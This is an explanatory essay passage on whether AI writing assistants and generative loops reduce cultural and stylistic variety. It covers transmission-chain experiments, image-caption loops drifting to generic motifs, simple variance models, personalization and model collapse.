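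The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior and that each learns from one person. When people learn from several speakers, the long-run mix does not have to match the prior. Still, experiments show that a weak bias can have a large effect. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two in which participants passed an invented language along a chain. Unpredictable variation gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak bias against it.

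### The telephone game

The anthropologist Dan Sperber started a tradition of research on how people change what they retell. If the changes tend in one direction, repeated copying moves many different starting versions towards a particular form, called an attractor. Researchers look for attractors with transmission chains, which work like the game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932 and found that people simplified stories, emphasized a few details and made the rest fit what they already knew.

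In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 1,800 chains with six language models. Each chain began with one of 20 human-written texts and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each output went to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction. After 50 steps, the team compared the first and last texts on toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

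For each property, they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is 0, the starting text has no effect on the final value, and if s is 1, the original differences between texts remain in full. The attractor is at I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. Suppose I is 0.4 and s is 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The attractor is then at 0.5, with a strength of 0.8. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.3 after 50 steps, and another 50 would bring it to 0.46.

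The team found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property, but the criterion was loose. Any fitted line with a slope between −1 and 1 counted, even if most of the original differences remained. A straight line also allows for only one attractor, yet the positivity of texts from two Llama models split into two groups.

Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. So a person who asks a chatbot to reword a paragraph probably passes on more of the original than someone who asks it to continue the paragraph. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero.

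In tests with Llama 3 8B, raising the temperature, which makes output more random, strengthened the attraction when the model rephrased or took inspiration from a text. Perez and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature loosens the constraints on what the model writes, which would let its own tendencies influence the text more.

Tests of single answers can also be misleading about the effects of repeated use. When the task was to write a text inspired by another, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. The direction of drift also differed between models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

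These four properties capture little of a text's content, since two cheerful texts of the same length can be about different things. Some of the attractors may not be new to human culture. In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield found that chains of language models favored the same kinds of content as people do, including gender stereotypes, threats and social information. Where a model's bias matches the human one, passing a story through the model may change it in mostly the same ways as human retelling would.

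### Pictures that turn into lighthouses

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) tracked content more directly. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, and a second model, LLaVA, described it in up to 50 words. The description became the next prompt. Each run repeated this loop 100 times, and there were 700 runs, one for each combination of 100 varied starting prompts and seven LLaVA temperatures.

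One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents for a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed what might be a politician in front of a newspaper. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, and then a luxurious room with red decor.

The team sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. They call the result "visual elevator music". The same motifs appeared at every temperature, and loops using 16 pairings of other generators and describers also settled on a few motifs. The describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed from one step to the next, and the image generator explained only 0.2%.

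A 50-word description omits most of a picture, so the generator fills in the rest with its defaults. The next description includes some of those defaults, and after enough rounds little else remains. The instructions probably contributed too, because LLaVA was told to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms", which suit grand subjects better than ordinary ones. Asking for a plain list of the objects in each picture might produce different results.

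Hintze and colleagues write that all the runs reached "nearly identical visuals", but their groups include sports, food and animals in dramatic landscapes. The count of 12 groups is also uncertain. The same method found between 14 and 20 groups at single temperatures, and the team does not report how many it would have found among the starting prompts. It is much clearer that the runs drifted away from their original subjects than exactly how many groups they ended in.

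In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, some loops suddenly switched to a different generic motif after several hundred rounds, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*. A chain of learners who sample from their beliefs would behave similarly, staying at likely forms for long periods and occasionally jumping between them.

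Arend Hintze attributes the motifs to what people like to photograph. Lighthouses were also the most common setting in the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected, though they were rare in the training data the two could check. Nobody has counted how common the motifs are in the image models' training data, so frequency is a plausible but unestablished explanation.

In another loop experiment, *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that similarity scores between successive pictures were usually above 0.75 from the second round onward. Each loop therefore settled quickly, but this does not show that different loops settled on the same picture.

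Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) takes the results as a sign that culture could stagnate even if developers never train models on their own output, though it acknowledges that culture has adapted to earlier technologies. The loops are a poor guide to culture as a whole because they leave out selection. For example, a person who asked for a picture of a prime minister and got a red drawing room would try again. Hintze and colleagues cite experiments in which people who communicated through drawings kept more variety when they could respond to one another.

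### If everyone moves a little towards the same assistant

In a population, many people use the same tools at once. To see what this could do, we can treat each writer's style as a number, such as average sentence length. At every step, each writer moves a fraction w of the way towards a shared assistant:

new style = (1 − w) × old style + w × assistant's style.

Each step multiplies the difference between any two writers by 1 − w. Variance depends on squared differences, so each step multiplies it by (1 − w)². If w is 0.1, variance falls to 81% of its original level after one step and to about 12% after ten.

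People also invent things and borrow from other sources. If this adds an amount s to the variance at each step, the variance settles where gains and losses are equal:

long-run variance = s / (1 − (1 − w)²).

With w at 0.1, this is about 5.3 times s, so variety never vanishes.

Whether that is a large loss depends on how much variety there was before the assistant arrived. Fresh variation alone would make variance grow forever, so something must already have been holding it back, such as schools, editors and fashion. Suppose these influences moved writers 10% of the way towards a common style at each step, exactly balancing fresh variation. The last column of the table shows where variance would settle once the assistant's pull was added.

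| Assistant's pull (w) | Variance after ten steps, with no other influences | Long-run variance, with fresh variation and the older influences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 32% |

An assistant that pulled as hard as schools, editors and fashion combined would therefore cut variance by a little under half, a big change but much smaller than the near-total loss in the middle column.

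Both columns assume that the pull accumulates. If a chatbot only edits people's texts and they go back to their own style each time, a pull of 0.1 reduces the variance of the published texts by 19% and no further. The experiments in which people stopped using AI fit this better than steady accumulation, since most of the added similarity disappeared, though perhaps not all of it.

Averaging also suits sentence length better than metaphors, because two metaphors can't be averaged. The formula for switching between languages works better for choices like this. If, at each step, 10% of the writers who use other metaphors switch to the river metaphor and 2% of its users switch away, its share settles at 10/(10 + 2), or 83%.

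Making the assistant's suggestions more random would not help much if writers blend them into their style. Suppose each writer's style moved 10% of the way towards a new random suggestion at every step, and the suggestions varied as much as the writers' styles originally did. With no other source of variation, the variance between writers would still fall to about 5% of its original value, because each writer would be averaging many suggestions. Variety would last only if each person's assistant differed consistently from other people's.

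### Shared and personalized assistants

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, compare these possibilities mathematically. In their model, each writer has a preferred style that never changes, and moves step by step towards a compromise:

target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style.

λ is the strength of the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. How quickly writers adapt affects only how soon they reach the target. If everyone shares an assistant, the differences between writers end up at 1 − λ times the differences between their preferred styles. If λ is 0.3, variance falls to 49% and stays there. Variance disappears only if λ is 1, which gives the simple averaging calculation again.

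Thejaswi and colleagues show that if all writers conform equally to a shared assistant, continually updating it with its users' text doesn't change how far apart their styles end up. It changes only the style they gather around. A fixed assistant pulls them towards the style it started with, while an updated one ends up at a weighted average of the writers' own preferred styles.

Personalization preserves variety. Let ρ be the weight each assistant's updates give to its own user's writing, and 1 − ρ the weight they give to everyone's writing. The differences between writers then settle at (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) times the differences between their preferred styles. The table gives the resulting variance.

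| Pressure to conform (λ) | Shared assistant, fixed or updated | Personalized, ρ = 2/3 | Personalized, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | 85% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 18% | 100% |

With ρ at 1, each assistant ends up writing exactly as its user prefers, so the user has no other style to conform to. In simulations with 100 writers, raising ρ from 0 to 1 tripled a different measure of variety, from 0.057 to 0.171. Updating a shared assistant did reduce variety somewhat in those simulations, partly because writers conformed to different degrees and partly because the measure also depends on which style they gather around.

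A product marketed as personalized can still have a low ρ. Leek (2026), in *Temperature Zero for Culture*, argues that more personal data has made people's surroundings more alike, citing apartments and cafés that look the same in every city. These examples concern recommendation algorithms, which choose among existing things, so they are only indirect evidence about writing assistants. But a writing assistant that was given a user's name and job and still took its style from everyone would have the same problem.

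The model's most optimistic assumption is that preferred styles never change. People's preferences depend partly on what they read, and the spread of "delve" in podcasts suggests that at least some vocabulary can shift. If preferred styles also moved towards the assistant's style, variance would keep falling, as in the averaging calculation.

#### When writers choose how much to conform

Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose λ for themselves. Writers gain b from sounding clear and polished, which here means close to the assistant's style. They lose c by giving up their own style and gain θ from being different from other writers. If b is greater than θ, the best choice for each writer is

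λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c),

and otherwise it is not to conform at all.

Suppose b is 3 and c is 1. If θ is also 1, everyone chooses a λ of 2/3, which leaves 11% of the variance. The group would be better off with a λ of 1/2, which would leave 25%, because each writer's distinctiveness also makes the others stand out. Writers deciding alone have no reason to consider this benefit to others. If θ rises to 3, nobody conforms.

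This gives a precise form to the social dilemma that Doshi and Hauser described, but it doesn't show that writers are in one. The gap between individual and group interests follows from the assumption that people value being different from one another. The formulas also assume that writers differ from the assistant in ways unrelated to each other. Nobody has measured b, c or θ for real writers.

### When training on model output destroys variety

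Chatbots also learn from text that other chatbots wrote. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained on one another's output over several generations can collapse, with rare content disappearing first. The outcome depends heavily on the conditions. Hintze and colleagues describe this loss as inevitable, while Perez and colleagues write that it happens only sometimes.

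Chance is one cause of lost variety. Suppose each new model learns from 1,000 texts by the previous one and reproduces the proportions of ideas in them exactly. An idea that the previous model puts in one text in a thousand, on average, has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample, and if it doesn't appear, no later model can recover it. Common ideas last much longer. The chance that two random texts contain different ideas falls by only a thousandth of its value per generation, so it would take about 690 generations to halve.

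A little human writing largely prevents this kind of loss. If 1% of every sample came from the original human texts, about 95% of the variety would remain indefinitely. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models avoided collapse when each generation's output was added to the original data instead of replacing it.

Variety disappears much faster if each model also favors its most likely answers. In the earlier example with three metaphors for time, a temperature of 0.5 raised the river's share from 45% to 57%. A second model trained on that output and sampled the same way uses the river 77% of the time, a third 95% and a fourth 99.8%. If people had written half of the training text for each new model, the river's share would level off at about 89%. Human text can therefore prevent a complete collapse, but the output can still be far less varied than what people write.

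Developers can filter an overused word out of their training data, as OpenAI did with "goblin", or select examples for variety, so they don't have to train on whatever their models produce most often. The outcome depends on how much human text they keep and what they select for, and outsiders usually can't see either.

### Why the narrowing might not last

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, warns that many small losses of variety could add up until people find it harder to interpret their own experiences or imagine alternatives. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) suggests that less variation could stall cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation improves on what it inherited by choosing the better of several different ideas.

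In Liu Xia's report, Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento who co-wrote *Machine culture*, points out that globalization has reduced variety by some broad measures, such as the number of languages, while new cultures keep emerging on a smaller scale. One measure is therefore not enough to infer the fate of a whole culture. But some losses, such as the death of a language, can be permanent even in a culture that keeps producing new things.

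Liu Xia attributes cultural resilience to people's wish to be distinctive, which grows stronger when they fear that readers will take their work for a machine's. In the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, a stronger wish would raise θ, and a large enough rise would stop people from conforming. It could also slow the spread of an AI style, because the style becomes less attractive as more people use it. However, people add variety only if they move away from the style in different directions, rather than all avoiding the same few words.

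The strongest evidence that machines can make people more inventive comes from the board game Go. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They found that after programs surpassed the best humans, players made better decisions and more often played moves with no earlier record. Brinkmann and colleagues also cite Go as a case in which machines led people to try new approaches.

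Go differs from writing in ways that favor this result. Players can find out whether a strange move helps them win, and the strongest programs learned largely by playing against themselves, so they could discover moves that no human had tried. A writing assistant learns from human text and from raters who lean towards the familiar, and there is no comparable test of whether an unusual metaphor is good. Novelty can also rise while players become more alike, as would happen if every professional learned the same new opening from the same program.

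### Measurements that would decide between the forecasts

Most of the disagreement is over a few quantities that researchers could measure. The most important is how much of the assistant's pull remains when people write without it. A study could randomly assign writers to use an assistant or not for a year and collect samples of their unassisted writing every month. If the variance of the assistant users' unassisted writing fell by 2% relative to the control group, w would be about 0.01 per year. By the earlier calculation, that would reduce variance by about 8% in the long run if older influences pulled ten times as hard.

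Fresh variation is harder to measure because it mixes with everything else. Researchers could see how quickly new words and forms appear among people who rarely use AI, or track whether variety returns when a group stops using it.

Personalization is easier to test. Researchers could send the same request from many long-standing accounts and check whether the answers vary as much as the account holders' own writing. If the answers were nearly identical, ρ would be close to zero. To estimate the wish for distinctiveness, researchers could tell some writers that most others had used the same assistant, and see whether they edited its suggestions more than writers who were not told.

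The forecasts are hard to tell apart with only a few years of published writing. Suppose w is 0.05 per year. The table compares variance with and without fresh variation, using the same older influences as before.

| Years | No fresh variation or other influences | With fresh variation and the older influences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 74% | 82% |
| 5 | 60% | 77% |
| 10 | 36% | 72% |

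After one year, the difference is only two points, which a change in who publishes could easily hide. The rate of loss distinguishes the two cases sooner than the level of variance does. Writing loses nearly 10% of its remaining variance every year without fresh variation, whereas with it the annual loss falls from 8% in the first year to 3% in the fifth and under 1% in the tenth.
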